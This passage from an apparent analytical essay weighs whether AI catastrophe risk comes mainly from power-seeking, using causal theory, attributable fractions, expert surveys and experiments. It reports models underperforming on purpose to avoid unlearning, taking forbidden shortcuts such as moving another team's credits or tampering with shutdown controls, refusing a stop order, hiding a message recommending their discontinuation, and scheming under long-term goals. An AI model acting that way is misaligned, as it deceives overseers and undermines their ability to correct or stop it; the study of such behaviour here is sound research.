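| What the system does instead | Likely result | Is the causal claim true? | How informative is the contrast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the same goal modestly | People notice the harm and stop it | Yes | Very, because little else changes |
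| Fails at random | People usually contain the damage | Yes, but the goal is absent too | Less, because two things change |
| Obeys a user who wants to wreck one port | People contain the damage | Yes, but the aim is also smaller | Less, for the same reason |
| Obeys a user who wants to rule the world | People lose control permanently | No, because the contained accident never happens | Only about who ends up in control |

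The first entry is the most useful because the system keeps its bad goal and its abilities but doesn't resist shutdown. This assumes that people notice the harm in time. If the harm were so slow that nobody noticed it until it was irreversible, a system that pursued its goal modestly would also cause a catastrophe, and the claim would be false.

A system that fails at random might send ships to the wrong ports, but it wouldn't work against the people trying to fix it. Seeking power therefore made a difference, but so did having any stable goal. Lipton acknowledges that his account doesn't resolve cases with several differences. Here we can separate the two by returning to the modest system, which has the goal but doesn't seek power. We would need evidence to know how often advanced AI would fail randomly.

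The malicious users have separate rows because they give opposite results. In *Causation and contrast classes*, Northcott (2008) allows the cause and the effect each to be contrasted with a whole class of alternatives. But he argues that causation is well defined only if all or none of the alternatives to the cause are related in the right way to the alternatives to the effect. "Obeying a malicious user" includes both the vandal and the would-be ruler, so the claim that seeking power, rather than obeying a malicious user, caused the loss of control isn't yet clear enough to be true or false.

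In the case of the would-be ruler, the AI's power-seeking is like setting the switch to local rather than express. It doesn't explain why humanity lost control, since that would have happened anyway, but it may explain why the AI has control rather than the user. The Difference Condition gives the same results as the first three rows of the table, since power-seeking is a cause of the loss of control and has no counterpart in those contrasting cases. The result for the would-be ruler is less clear, because Lipton doesn't define what counts as a counterpart. If "power-seeking" includes what people do, the user's bid for power is a counterpart of the AI's, and the AI's power-seeking fails the condition. If it includes only what AI systems do on their own initiative, there is no counterpart, but there is still no contained accident to compare with the loss of control.

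### Who chooses the contrast?

If an arsonist burns down a warehouse, the arsonist made the difference compared with a situation in which the warehouse is still standing, but the builder made the difference compared with one in which there was never a warehouse. Broadbent points out that we imprison the arsonist and may hire the builder again, but that contrastive theories don't explain why the first comparison is the right one. An AI company whose system took over could exploit this gap by comparing the result with a world without advanced AI and blaming whoever invented the technology.

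Broadbent quotes Lipton's reply that a theory of explanation should account for what a choice of contrast does, not for why we choose one contrast over another. Broadbent accepts that this may be enough for explanation, but he thinks it is inadequate for law and morality, because it isn't up to us whether the arsonist or the builder committed the crime.

His own proposal is that, unless the context suggests otherwise, we compare what happened with the nearest possible situation in which the effect did not occur. Something then counts as a cause only if it wouldn't have happened had the effect not happened, which reverses the but-for test. Suppose you walk into a room and see someone holding a lit match. Had the match been unlit, you would have assumed that nobody had struck it, not that the room had no oxygen. So striking the match passes the test and the oxygen fails. In a factory chamber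 that normally contains no oxygen, you would instead have assumed that no oxygen had leaked in, so there the oxygen passes.

In the running example, leaving out the other routes (D), if we learn only that there was no takeover, the probability that the AI didn't seek power is 0.9/0.92, or about 98%. The probability that safeguards were good is only 0.2/0.92, or about 22%. The default contrast is therefore a world in which the AI didn't seek power, and power-seeking passes the test. But if the probability of power-seeking is 0.9 instead of 0.1, the two figures become 36% and 71%, and the default contrast is a world with good safeguards. The models of causal selection show the same reversal. Broadbent thinks it helps explain why people pick different causes in different settings. But it also means we can't use the default to decide whether to blame power-seeking or weak safeguards unless we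 first agree on how common each is.

The word "nearest" can also lead to odd results. Suppose an engineer fell asleep and missed an alarm that would have exposed the takeover. A world where she stays awake is very close to ours, and the AI still seeks power in it. If that is the nearest world without a takeover, the engineer's nap passes the test but power-seeking doesn't. Which worlds count as nearest also depends on context. Broadbent accepts that in a chemistry lesson about flames, a room without oxygen might be among the nearest alternatives to a lit match.

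Lipton had already given a reason to doubt that "rather than not happening" is a clear enough contrast. A runner can lose a race in so many ways that we can't say how things would have been different if the winner had lost. A takeover could likewise fail to happen because the AI didn't seek power, because someone caught it, or because the company went bankrupt first. Naming a specific alternative narrows down the possibilities. Comparing two actual cases also holds fixed everything they share, including things nobody knows about. For example, if two versions of a model differ only in the last stage of training and only one of them seeks power, we can set aside their earlier training without understanding it.

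Conversation doesn't always supply the contrasts either. If a king eats soup and dies, we can ask whether the soup killed him without thinking of anything else he might have eaten. Schaffer admits he has no satisfactory account of how context could provide one alternative for the cause and another for the effect, so for now it is safest to state both.

### Disagreeing about the cause but not the facts

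After a car accident, an engineer says the poor road caused it. A detective disagrees and says the drunk driver caused it. They may agree about the state of the road and how much the driver had drunk. On Schaffer's view, both can be right, because the engineer is comparing the road with a better one and the detective is comparing the driver with a sober one.

Lewis and others would say that the detective's denial is, strictly speaking, false and that the engineer's claim is true but irrelevant. Schaffer replies that people don't treat such claims as irrelevant truths. He borrows Kierkegaard's story of a madman who keeps announcing that the earth is round. The remark is irrelevant, but no sensible person responds by denying it. Forest rangers, however, will deny outright that oxygen caused a fire. Schaffer doesn't consider this argument decisive, but it fits the way people argue about causes.

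Suppose two people agree that training gave the supply-chain system a bad goal, that the company released it without an independent test, and that it then sought power and took over. One says that power-seeking was the cause. The other says, "No, it was the reckless release." With the contrasts filled in, their claims might be:

- Seeking power, rather than pursuing the same goal modestly, caused a permanent loss of control rather than a contained accident.
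- Releasing the system untested, rather than testing it first, caused a permanent loss of control rather than a failed attempt in the laboratory.

Both claims can be true, and each person can accept the other's. If one of them still objects, the two probably disagree about what would have happened in one of the alternatives. The first person may think, for example, that the system would have passed the test by hiding its goals, or would have escaped from the laboratory. Evidence about AI and security could help settle that disagreement. They might also accept both claims but disagree about whether the company deserves the blame, which depends on what it owed the public as well as what caused the takeover.

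## How much of the risk of AI catastrophe could be due to power-seeking?

Two people may agree that the power-seeking and the reckless release both caused the loss of control and still disagree about which contributed more. The word "mainly" can lead to this sort of disagreement because it can refer to three amounts. The first is the share of the total probability of catastrophe that comes from cases where power-seeking is among the causes, which is 81% in the running example. The second is how much of the total probability would disappear if AI systems stopped seeking power. The third is how much power-seeking contributes to a single catastrophe, compared with the weak safeguards and everything else that made it possible.

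The involvement claim is about the first amount and the share claim is about the second. None of the five versions of the claim covers the third amount, and it's doubtful that it exists. Epidemiologists have run into the same problems when trying to say how much disease is due to smoking or obesity.

### The attributable fraction

The standard measure of the second amount is the *attributable fraction*. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it by comparing the average risk of a disease in a whole population with the average risk among people not exposed to some factor:

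attributable fraction = [Pr(disease) − Pr(disease, given no exposure)] / Pr(disease)

In the running example, the "disease" is a catastrophe and the "exposure" is power-seeking. The total risk is 0.0984, and it would be 0.02 without power-seeking. The attributable fraction is therefore 0.0784/0.0984, or about 80%, so the share claim is true in the example.

Like the relative-risk formula, Levine's formula can give the wrong answer if the systems that seek power also differ in other ways from those that don't. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* avoids this by defining the fraction using an intervention that removes the exposure from everyone. In the earlier model where misalignment makes both power-seeking and the other routes more likely, the total risk is 0.0952. Levine's formula gives a fraction of 84%, but removing power-seeking would leave a risk of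 0.02, so the correct fraction is 79%.

The attributable fraction can also be much smaller than the share of cases that a factor helped cause. Levine cites the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins, who distinguish *excess* cases, which would not have happened without the exposure, from *etiologic* cases, in which the exposure was one of the causes. This is the difference between dependence and involvement. In the earlier example where people were already handing over control in 90% of takeovers, power-seeking was a cause of 81% of catastrophes, but its attributable fraction was 8%.

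### Why the shares add up to 178%

We can calculate the same fraction for the other factors in the running example.

| What we remove | Risk that remains | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (P) | 0.02 | 80% |
| Weak safeguards (W) | 0.02 | 80% |
| Other routes (D) | 0.08 | 19% |
| Power-seeking and weak safeguards together | 0.02 | 80% |

The first three fractions add up to about 178% because we count some catastrophes twice. A takeover needs both power-seeking and weak safeguards, so removing either one prevents the same catastrophes as removing both.

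*The causal pie model* gives a more extreme case from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. The lights in a house need bulbs, wires, switches that are on, a power grid and a power source. If any one of these is missing, there is no light, so each is responsible for 100% of it, and the total is 500%. Adding a fuse to the list would raise the total to 600%.

So even if power-seeking accounts for 80% of the risk, inadequate safeguards, commercial pressure and other causes could together account for more than 20%. Levine describes some people overlooking this in discussions of breast cancer. They took a finding that the major known risk factors had an attributable fraction of about 25% to mean that 75% of the disease was due to something unknown. But an unknown factor could also be necessary for many of the cases in the 25%.

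We can get shares that add up to 100% by dividing the risk among complete combinations of causes instead of single factors. Rothman calls each combination that is enough to produce the outcome a *causal pie*. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights for classes of such pies that sum to 100%. In the running example, one pie consists of power-seeking and weak safeguards, and the other of D. The first alone accounts for about 80% of the risk, the second alone for about 19%, and the two together for the remaining 2% or so, with rounding. These weights measure how much of the risk lies on the power-seeking route, but they don't divide that share between the AI that sought power and the people who left the safeguards weak.

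### Can we divide a single catastrophe among its causes?

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in the 1970s that in many cases we can't say how much of an outcome is due to each of its causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure what each contributed by counting his bricks. But if one man lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, but the same distinction applies to AI takeovers. If two AI systems seize ten ports between them, we can count the ports each one seized. If one AI system seizes all ten because a company gave it too much access, we can't measure how much the AI and the company each contributed.

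The philosopher Elliott Sober later made a related point. When two forces push on an object, we can work out what each would do by itself and add the results. We can't do this with a plant's genes and its soil, because neither would produce any growth alone, but we can still ask which makes more difference when it varies. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne for a stronger conclusion, that attempts to divide causation numerically among interacting factors are meaningless both for understanding the process and for planning how to intervene.

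We could still choose a rule that makes the shares add up to 100%. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, removes the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the risk falls when each one is removed. In the running example, it assigns 40% of the risk to power-seeking, 40% to weak safeguards and 20% to the other routes, so power-seeking is no longer responsible for most of the risk. But these shares depend on how finely we divide the factors. If the safeguards are weak only when monitoring and access controls both fail, we could count those two failures as separate factors. Keeping the overall probability of weak safeguards at 0.8, the share of power-seeking would then fall from 40% to 27%, even though the risk of catastrophe is unchanged.

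Philosophers also disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Alex Kaiserman thinks that one cause of an event can contribute more to it than another. Carolina Sartorio argues that causal contributions don't come in degrees, and that liability to attack in war can't depend on how much someone contributed. Sara Bernstein argues that the causal concepts we use in moral assessment conflict with one another, and that the leading theories of causation don't capture the differences in contribution that matter morally. If Sartorio is right, "power-seeking contributed most to this catastrophe" has no literal meaning, although a speaker may use it to mean that power-seeking was the rarest factor or the most blameworthy one.

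If Kaiserman is right, we would still need a way to measure each factor's contribution. We could use the amount by which each factor raised the probability of a takeover, which is 0.8 for power-seeking and 0.1 for weak safeguards. But each number is just the probability of the other factor. By improving its safeguards, a company could make its AI's power-seeking appear to contribute less, even if a takeover then happened in exactly the same way. The share of risk that an intervention would remove is better defined, and it is usually what we need to know to decide what to do.

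### If removing power-seeking makes misuse easier

The 80% figure assumes that the other routes stay at 0.02 after AI systems stop seeking power. Levine thinks epidemiologists pay too little attention to this kind of assumption. An attributable fraction describes what would happen if the risk among exposed people suddenly fell to that of everyone else while nothing else changed, and there may be no intervention that does this. For example, reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from reducing it through liposuction.

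The most obvious intervention against power-seeking is to align AI systems with what people want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligning systems that outperform humans at practically all intellectual work could make it easier for people to use AI to take over. Someone can't rely on such a system to help him set up a dictatorship if he can't get it to do what he wants, and alignment removes that obstacle.

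Developers already use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* to train models to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. This makes the models more helpful to everyone, including people with terrible aims. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can undo them. Developers also use *representation engineering*, which alters the patterns of activity inside a neural network and can make a model either less or more prone to seeking power.

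Suppose alignment stops all power-seeking by AI but also raises the probability of D from 0.02 to 0.05 because misuse becomes easier. The total risk then falls from 0.0984 to 0.05, a reduction of only 49%. This makes the share claim false, although it doesn't change how many catastrophes would involve power-seeking without alignment. The share claim is false whenever alignment raises the probability of D above 0.0492, about two and a half times its original level.

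Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Whether alignment helps a would-be dictator depends partly on whose goals the AI adopts. A system that gives weight to everyone's interests would be less useful to him than one that obeys its owner. They also consider a capable AI agent that aims to resist misuse and would probably succeed most of the time. But some safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct their goals from outside. Anyone who can correct a system's goals can also replace them with worse ones.

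The share therefore depends on how we remove the power-seeking. As in an earlier example, the last row of this table assumes that half of D comes from people who use AI to seize power.

| What developers achieve | D afterward | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems never seek power on their own initiative, and nothing else changes | 0.02 | 80% |
| AI systems become obedient, which makes misuse easier | 0.05 | 49% |
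| AI systems refuse to seize power for anyone, including their owners | 0.01 | 90% |

The dependence claim is less sensitive to this because it concerns one AI system at a time. The share claim concerns a change to AI systems everywhere, which would-be dictators would notice and could respond to. So even if most AI catastrophes would not have happened without power-seeking, preventing power-seeking might not remove most of the risk.

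Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion about current techniques speculative, and we don't know whether a rise from 0.02 to 0.05 is realistic. But leaving D unchanged without giving a reason would be hard to defend.

### The strongest rivals

The size of D matters even if alignment has no side effects. In the running example, D is small by assumption. People who think D is large usually have one of a few routes in mind.

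The argument that people could use AI to seize power relies on much the same premise as the argument that AI could take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if a misaligned AI system could overpower humanity, whoever controls an aligned one could use it to do the same. This person might be the head of a company, a dictator who coerces the developers, or a thief with a stolen copy. Evidence that AI will be powerful enough to take over the world should therefore raise our estimates of both risks, and is not by itself a reason to think that power-seeking by AI accounts for most of the total. We would also need evidence about what goals AI systems will have and how well people will control them.

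Gradual disempowerment, described in a 2025 paper of that name by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, can happen without any seizure of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their view that the risk may come from several societal systems interacting while each moves away from human control. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to listen to them, and a company without human employees can't face a strike. Making each AI system safe wouldn't necessarily help, because the problem comes from the incentives to use AI.

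In a 2026 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, a coauthor of that work thinks humanity could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually, and that such an outcome could be more likely than not. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, as summarized by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, describes another slow route, in which AI disruptions weaken one part of society after another until a shock that people could once have absorbed sets off a collapse.

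A third possibility is *war*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superhuman AI could start a war. Each side might fear that the other's AI was about to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make its nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. Even if unfounded, this fear could make a government quick to strike in a crisis, and automated systems would leave less time to discover the mistake. Some analysts doubt that AI could make nuclear forces this vulnerable. The paper cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect them even against superhuman AI.

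Rendall and colleagues also argue that a race would make a loss of control to AI more likely, because it encourages both sides to skimp on safety. The race is therefore a common cause of several routes to catastrophe, including power-seeking. If ending it halved the probabilities of power-seeking, weak safeguards and the other routes in the running example, the total risk would fall by 70%, from 0.0984 to about 0.03, although AI systems would still sometimes seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend measures such as slowing the race and requiring outside experts to assess AI systems before their release, because they expect these measures to reduce both takeover and misuse.

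### Asking experts, and asking AI

No AI catastrophe has happened, so estimates of how the risk divides among these routes rely on judgment. The most direct attempt dates from August 2020, when 75 researchers in AI safety and governance estimated how likely each of several scenarios was, given that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The median answers for the five named scenarios, which included war and misuse, were all between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The researchers disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one gave an answer of 70% or more.

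Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI, and the median researcher gave them a total of 50%. One of the three, Christiano's story about goals that are easy to measure, doesn't need power-seeking. If we leave it out, the total for power-seeking is probably well under half. The survey predates today's AI agents, so it is better evidence of opinion in 2020 than of where the risk lies now.

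Newer surveys have more respondents but different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They estimated the probability that each risk would lead to catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations took no further precautions against it.

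| Risk | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |

The estimate for AI misalignment was about 17%, falling to 9% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%, so the estimates add up to more than 180% and can't be shares of one total. The categories overlap heavily, since "dangerous capabilities" can do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and the experts didn't estimate the probability that at least one of these catastrophes would happen. They also counted events that caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are much smaller than the AI catastrophes in this debate.

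Despite these limits, the study is some evidence that the other routes aren't negligible. Experts thought AI-driven concentration of power among people was about as likely as misaligned AI to cause serious harm. The study doesn't show that the two are also about equally likely to kill a large part of humanity, because the routes that most often cause moderate harm may not be those that cause the worst harm.

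People who work on existential risk have also come to put more weight on AI-enabled takeovers by people. Of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field who answered a survey in February 2026, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing such takeovers. On average, respondents wanted slightly less effort to go into preventing takeovers by misaligned AI. But the survey asked where additional effort should go, not which danger was greater. A person could think that misaligned AI accounts for 80% of the risk and still give these answers if it already receives 95% of the effort.

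*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, and for the most likely primary cause. The median probability was 10%. The models named loss of control over "rogue AI" as the primary cause in 88% of answers, an AI race in 10%, and malicious use in hardly any.

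The 88% is the share of answers that named rogue AI, not the share of risk that comes from it. If every model had assigned 40% of the risk to rogue AI and 20% to each of the other three options, all of them would have named rogue AI. Kauk acknowledged in the prompt that the causes could interact, but still required the models to choose one. If a race leads a company to release a system that takes over, both the race and the rogue AI are causes of the catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead treat races as a factor that makes misuse, misalignment and harm to social systems all more likely, and expect most real risks to combine several causes.

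The "rogue AI" option also included systems that pursue a flawed objective to an extreme or whose goals drift, whether or not they seek power. Kauk doubts that the 241 answers are independent judgments, since the models probably learned them from what people have written about AI.

### Where the borderline cases go

A survey with better questions would still need to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the risk this century of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of this risk to AI. Experts who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Those who gave lower shares thought that other dangers would remain substantial in their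 own right. They disagree partly about the future and partly about whether, say, a nuclear war in which both sides used AI counts as an AI catastrophe.

The share of risk due to power-seeking depends on which catastrophes we count as involving AI, and which of those we count as involving power-seeking. Broad categories raise this share. For example, Levine notes that if we counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, its attributable fraction could be 100%, but we would learn nothing about what causes the disease.

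Imagine that every AI catastrophe belongs to exactly one of these kinds. The percentages are invented.

| Kind of catastrophe | Share of total risk |
|---|---|
| An AI system seizes power that nobody asked it to seize | 40% |
| People gradually hand control to AI systems, some of which also resist being replaced | 15% |
| An AI system persuades a leader to stage a coup | 5% |
| A leader stages a coup with the help of obedient AI | 15% |
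| A war, attack or accident without power-seeking by AI | 25% |

If we count only the first kind, power-seeking is the largest route but accounts for less than half of the risk. If we also count the second and third kinds, because AI systems sought some power in them, it accounts for 60%. Adding the leader with the obedient AI raises this to 75%. Two people could therefore accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether AI catastrophes come mainly from power-seeking.

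The second kind also shows why involvement isn't enough. Suppose that in two-thirds of those cases, people would have handed over control even if no AI system had resisted being replaced. Removing power-seeking would then prevent only 5 of the 15 percentage points of risk. Across all three kinds, removing it would prevent exactly 50% of the total risk, assuming no other risk increases. The share claim requires more than half, so it narrowly fails even though power-seeking is involved in most of the catastrophes.

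*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sorts existential outcomes by what happens instead of by cause. It separates those that follow a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of control. The probabilities of the two kinds add up to the total risk, whether or not the causes are independent. But misalignment, misuse and competition can each contribute to either kind, so a forecaster could give a precise probability for each without taking a view on how much of the risk is due to power-seeking.

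## What evidence could support or refute each version of the claim?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases to check for power-seeking. The evidence we have addresses separate questions: whether AI systems seek power, why they do it, whether people could stop them, and how likely other causes of catastrophe are. The five versions of the claim depend on the answers in different ways.

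| Version | What would make it more likely | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement | AI systems that keep seeking power across unrelated tasks | Signs that misuse, war or accidents could reach a catastrophic scale more easily than a takeover could |
| Dependence | Cases in which people take back decisions they had handed to AI, so that a gradual loss of control looks reversible | Reliance on AI that nobody can undo, so that a takeover would only hasten a disaster already under way |
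| Selection, for someone deciding what to fix | Power-seeking systems that get past one safeguard after another, or a cheap way to train power-seeking away | One cheap safeguard that stops every power-seeking system |
| Contrastive, with a contained accident as the alternative | Pairs of systems with the same bad goal, of which only the power-seeking one escapes control | Systems that never seek power but still do irreversible harm |
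| Share | Training that removes power-seeking without making misuse easier | Training that removes it but makes AI more useful to a would-be dictator |

Some findings would support one version of the claim and weaken another. For example, if nearly every advanced AI system turned out to seek power, the involvement claim would be more likely, but it would be harder to single out power-seeking as the cause on the ground that it is abnormal.

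Evidence about the other routes (D) matters too. In the running example, where D is 0.02, the involvement, dependence and share claims are all true as long as P has a probability above about 2.5%. If D were 0.05, that threshold would more than double.

### Why the same behavior fits several motives

In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya told the language model DeepSeek R1 that they were evaluating it for deployment. A file it could read stated that models scoring above 50% on some arithmetic questions would undergo "unlearning" instead of being deployed. R1 can score close to 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looks like self-preservation.

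R1's written reasoning suggested a more mundane explanation than self-protection. It repeatedly quoted a sentence about whether the developers could deploy it and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya reworded the file to remove the ambiguity but left the consequences of a high score in place. R1's rate of low scores fell to between 4% and 7%, close to its rate of honest mistakes. Similar changes reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 32% to zero. If either model had been protecting itself, it should have kept failing the test.

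Even an agent that isn't confused may break rules just to finish its current task. Extra access, more running time and freedom from interruption all help with this *task-bound cheating*. A system with a *lasting aim for power*, one that carries over from task to task, would take the same things. If instrumental convergence is true, we should expect this overlap, and we learn little about a system's goal by watching it reach for power. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more generally that concerning behavior isn't enough to establish misalignment.

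If an agent gives itself access rights it shouldn't have during a hard task, that is only weak evidence of a lasting aim. Suppose we leave confusion aside and start with even odds between a lasting aim and task-bound cheating. Suppose also that the probability of this behavior is 0.8 if the agent has a lasting aim and 0.6 if it aims only to finish the task. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds by the ratio of these two likelihoods. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:3, so our belief in a lasting aim rises from 50% to just 57%.

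Engineers then let the agent finish, tell it that it has passed, and check whether it keeps the rights. We think the probability that it keeps them is 0.7 if it has a lasting aim and 0.1 if it was only cheating. If it keeps them, we multiply the odds of a lasting aim by 7, which gives 28:3, and the probability rises to 90%. If it gives them up, we multiply the odds by 0.3/0.9 instead, and the probability falls to 31%.

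The second observation is less dramatic than the first, but it changes our belief much more because the two explanations make different predictions about it. It would be much less informative if the agent were clever enough to give up the rights to avoid suspicion. If that possibility lowered the probability of keeping them from 0.7 to 0.2, seeing an agent give them up would lower our belief only from 57% to 54%.

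In the running example, suppose that P, power-seeking on a catastrophic scale, has a probability of 0.18 if AI systems have a lasting aim for power and 0.02 if they only cheat on tasks. (The second figure isn't zero because the supply-chain system might seize the ports just to meet this week's delivery target.) Even odds between the two give the original probability of 0.1. Being 90% confident that the systems have a lasting aim raises the probability of P to about 0.16, and being 31% confident lowers it to about 0.07. It would drop below the 2.5% threshold only if we became about 97% sure that the cheating was task-bound. One reassuring test therefore falls far short of refuting the involvement, dependence or share claim.

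### Tests that tell the explanations apart

| What we change | Expected with a lasting aim for power | Expected with task-bound cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent unrelated tasks | It seeks power in most of them | It seeks power only where that helps finish the task |
| Let the agent win the task | It keeps what it took, or takes more | It stops |
| Stop rewarding success at any cost in training | It goes on seeking power, perhaps less openly | It cheats less |

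*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to the first two tests. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in small simulated offices with files, policies, logs and command-line tools. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run over budget. The agent should scale services down and ask for an extension, but it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to finish some analyses before its machine shuts down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls.

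The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or about 5%. This did not look like a general tendency to seek power, because three of the seven tasks accounted for 85% of the cases, two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of them, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also ran each task in eight versions, and the comparisons between versions are more informative than the overall rate.

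| Change to the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary version, with the shortcut forbidden | 4 |
| The official procedure no longer works | 37 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |

The last two rows are the most relevant. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake or for some later purpose would have a reason to take them when the rules allow it, whether or not they help with the present task. But once the shortcut stopped being useful, the models almost never took it, and telling them that success was critical made no difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 cases and found 83 in which the agent clearly used the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those, it had tried the official procedure first.

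When the official procedure failed in the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. So did giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck. We'd expect roughly the same from an employee who cuts corners under pressure. The tasks were short, though, and an agent with long-term plans might see nothing worth taking in a simulated office.

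The *SysAdmin* benchmark gave agents slightly longer to plan. Each agent did ten server tasks in a single conversation and could see the names of the tasks still to come, so it could have stored up tools or access rights for later. In some runs, Azarm and colleagues warned the agent that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Their automated judge found power-seeking in 1% of tasks with the warning and 2% without it, so the warning by itself didn't increase power-seeking. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by going back to repair tasks it had failed, and it stated openly that it was trying to get above 70%.

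One result in *SysAdmin* looks worse. Mid-run, the agents received a security alert, with the correct code, ordering them to abandon their work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 60% to 70%. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. Opus argued that the alert was a trick, since it came in a user's message and an attacker could have stolen the code. That argument could be an excuse for resisting interruption or the caution that developers want from an agent facing real attackers. A follow-up could test whether the agents still refuse when the alert comes through a channel they have good reason to trust.

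The third test requires access to a model's training. Alparslan and colleagues followed a small model through its training and found that answers favoring things like deception or evading shutdown were rarer at the end than at the start. The final version still gave such answers to 6 of the 19 questions that the first version had answered this way, and to 3 others that it had not. Preliminary results for a larger model in the same family show a drop from 36% to 22%. So training can reduce this behavior even when nobody intends it to, which counts somewhat against a fixed drive for power. But the training rewarded correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, and the study measured what the models said rather than what they did. A better test would train two copies of an agent, reward only one of them for finishing tasks by any means, and compare how both behave with real access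 to tools.

### When the incentives change

We can also test whether behavior follows incentives at all. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensity Inference*, for the UK AI Security Institute, with 23 models and over 600,000 runs. In one of their 11 scenarios, an assistant picks out the workplace messages that a chief executive should see, and they tested whether it hides a message that recommends discontinuing it. In another, they tested whether an AI spam filter marks a security alert about AI as spam.

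The experiment varied 12 features of the scenarios independently. Six were strategic, such as whether the AI was under threat, whether its goals conflicted with the humans', and whether hiding the message would achieve anything. The other six should make no difference to a system that simply calculates how to get what it wants. These included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to consult people when unsure.

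The two groups mattered about equally. Giving the AI a goal and putting its goal in conflict with the humans' goals each raised the odds of misbehavior by a factor of about 1.5. More capable models tended to react more strongly to a conflict of goals, though individual models varied a lot. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, concludes that models act somewhat as if they had goals at odds with their users', but cautions that a different choice of features might have changed the split between the two groups. It also leaves open whether a conflict of goals gives the model a motive to misbehave or just draws its attention to the opportunity.

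The absolute rates of misbehavior in this study mean little, because the models typically didn't misbehave at all in the first versions of the scenarios, and Järviniemi and colleagues altered the scenarios until they did. They tested their changes on random combinations of features to avoid tuning the scenarios to any one combination. If they had instead adjusted a scenario with a threat in it until a model misbehaved, misbehavior would probably have fallen when they removed the threat, even if the threat had nothing to do with it.

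In this group of experiments, giving a model an explicit long-term goal had the largest effect. *SchemeArena* (2026) reports that four models schemed in 74% to 81% of cases when their instructions included such a goal, and that adding pressure made little further difference. The models, which include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old, but the result suggests that P may depend as much on what people ask AI systems to do as on the goals those systems acquired in training. If companies routinely give agents long-term goals, power-seeking could become common even if no model has a lasting goal of its own.

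Motives can also combine, which limits what we can learn by changing one thing at a time. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose main client turned out to be using the product to surveil an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, and the rate came close to zero only when several other reasons for concern were removed as well. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after some of the other reasons were gone. Similarly, an agent might have a weak aim for power that we would notice only after removing its reasons to cheat.

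### METR's 44 incidents

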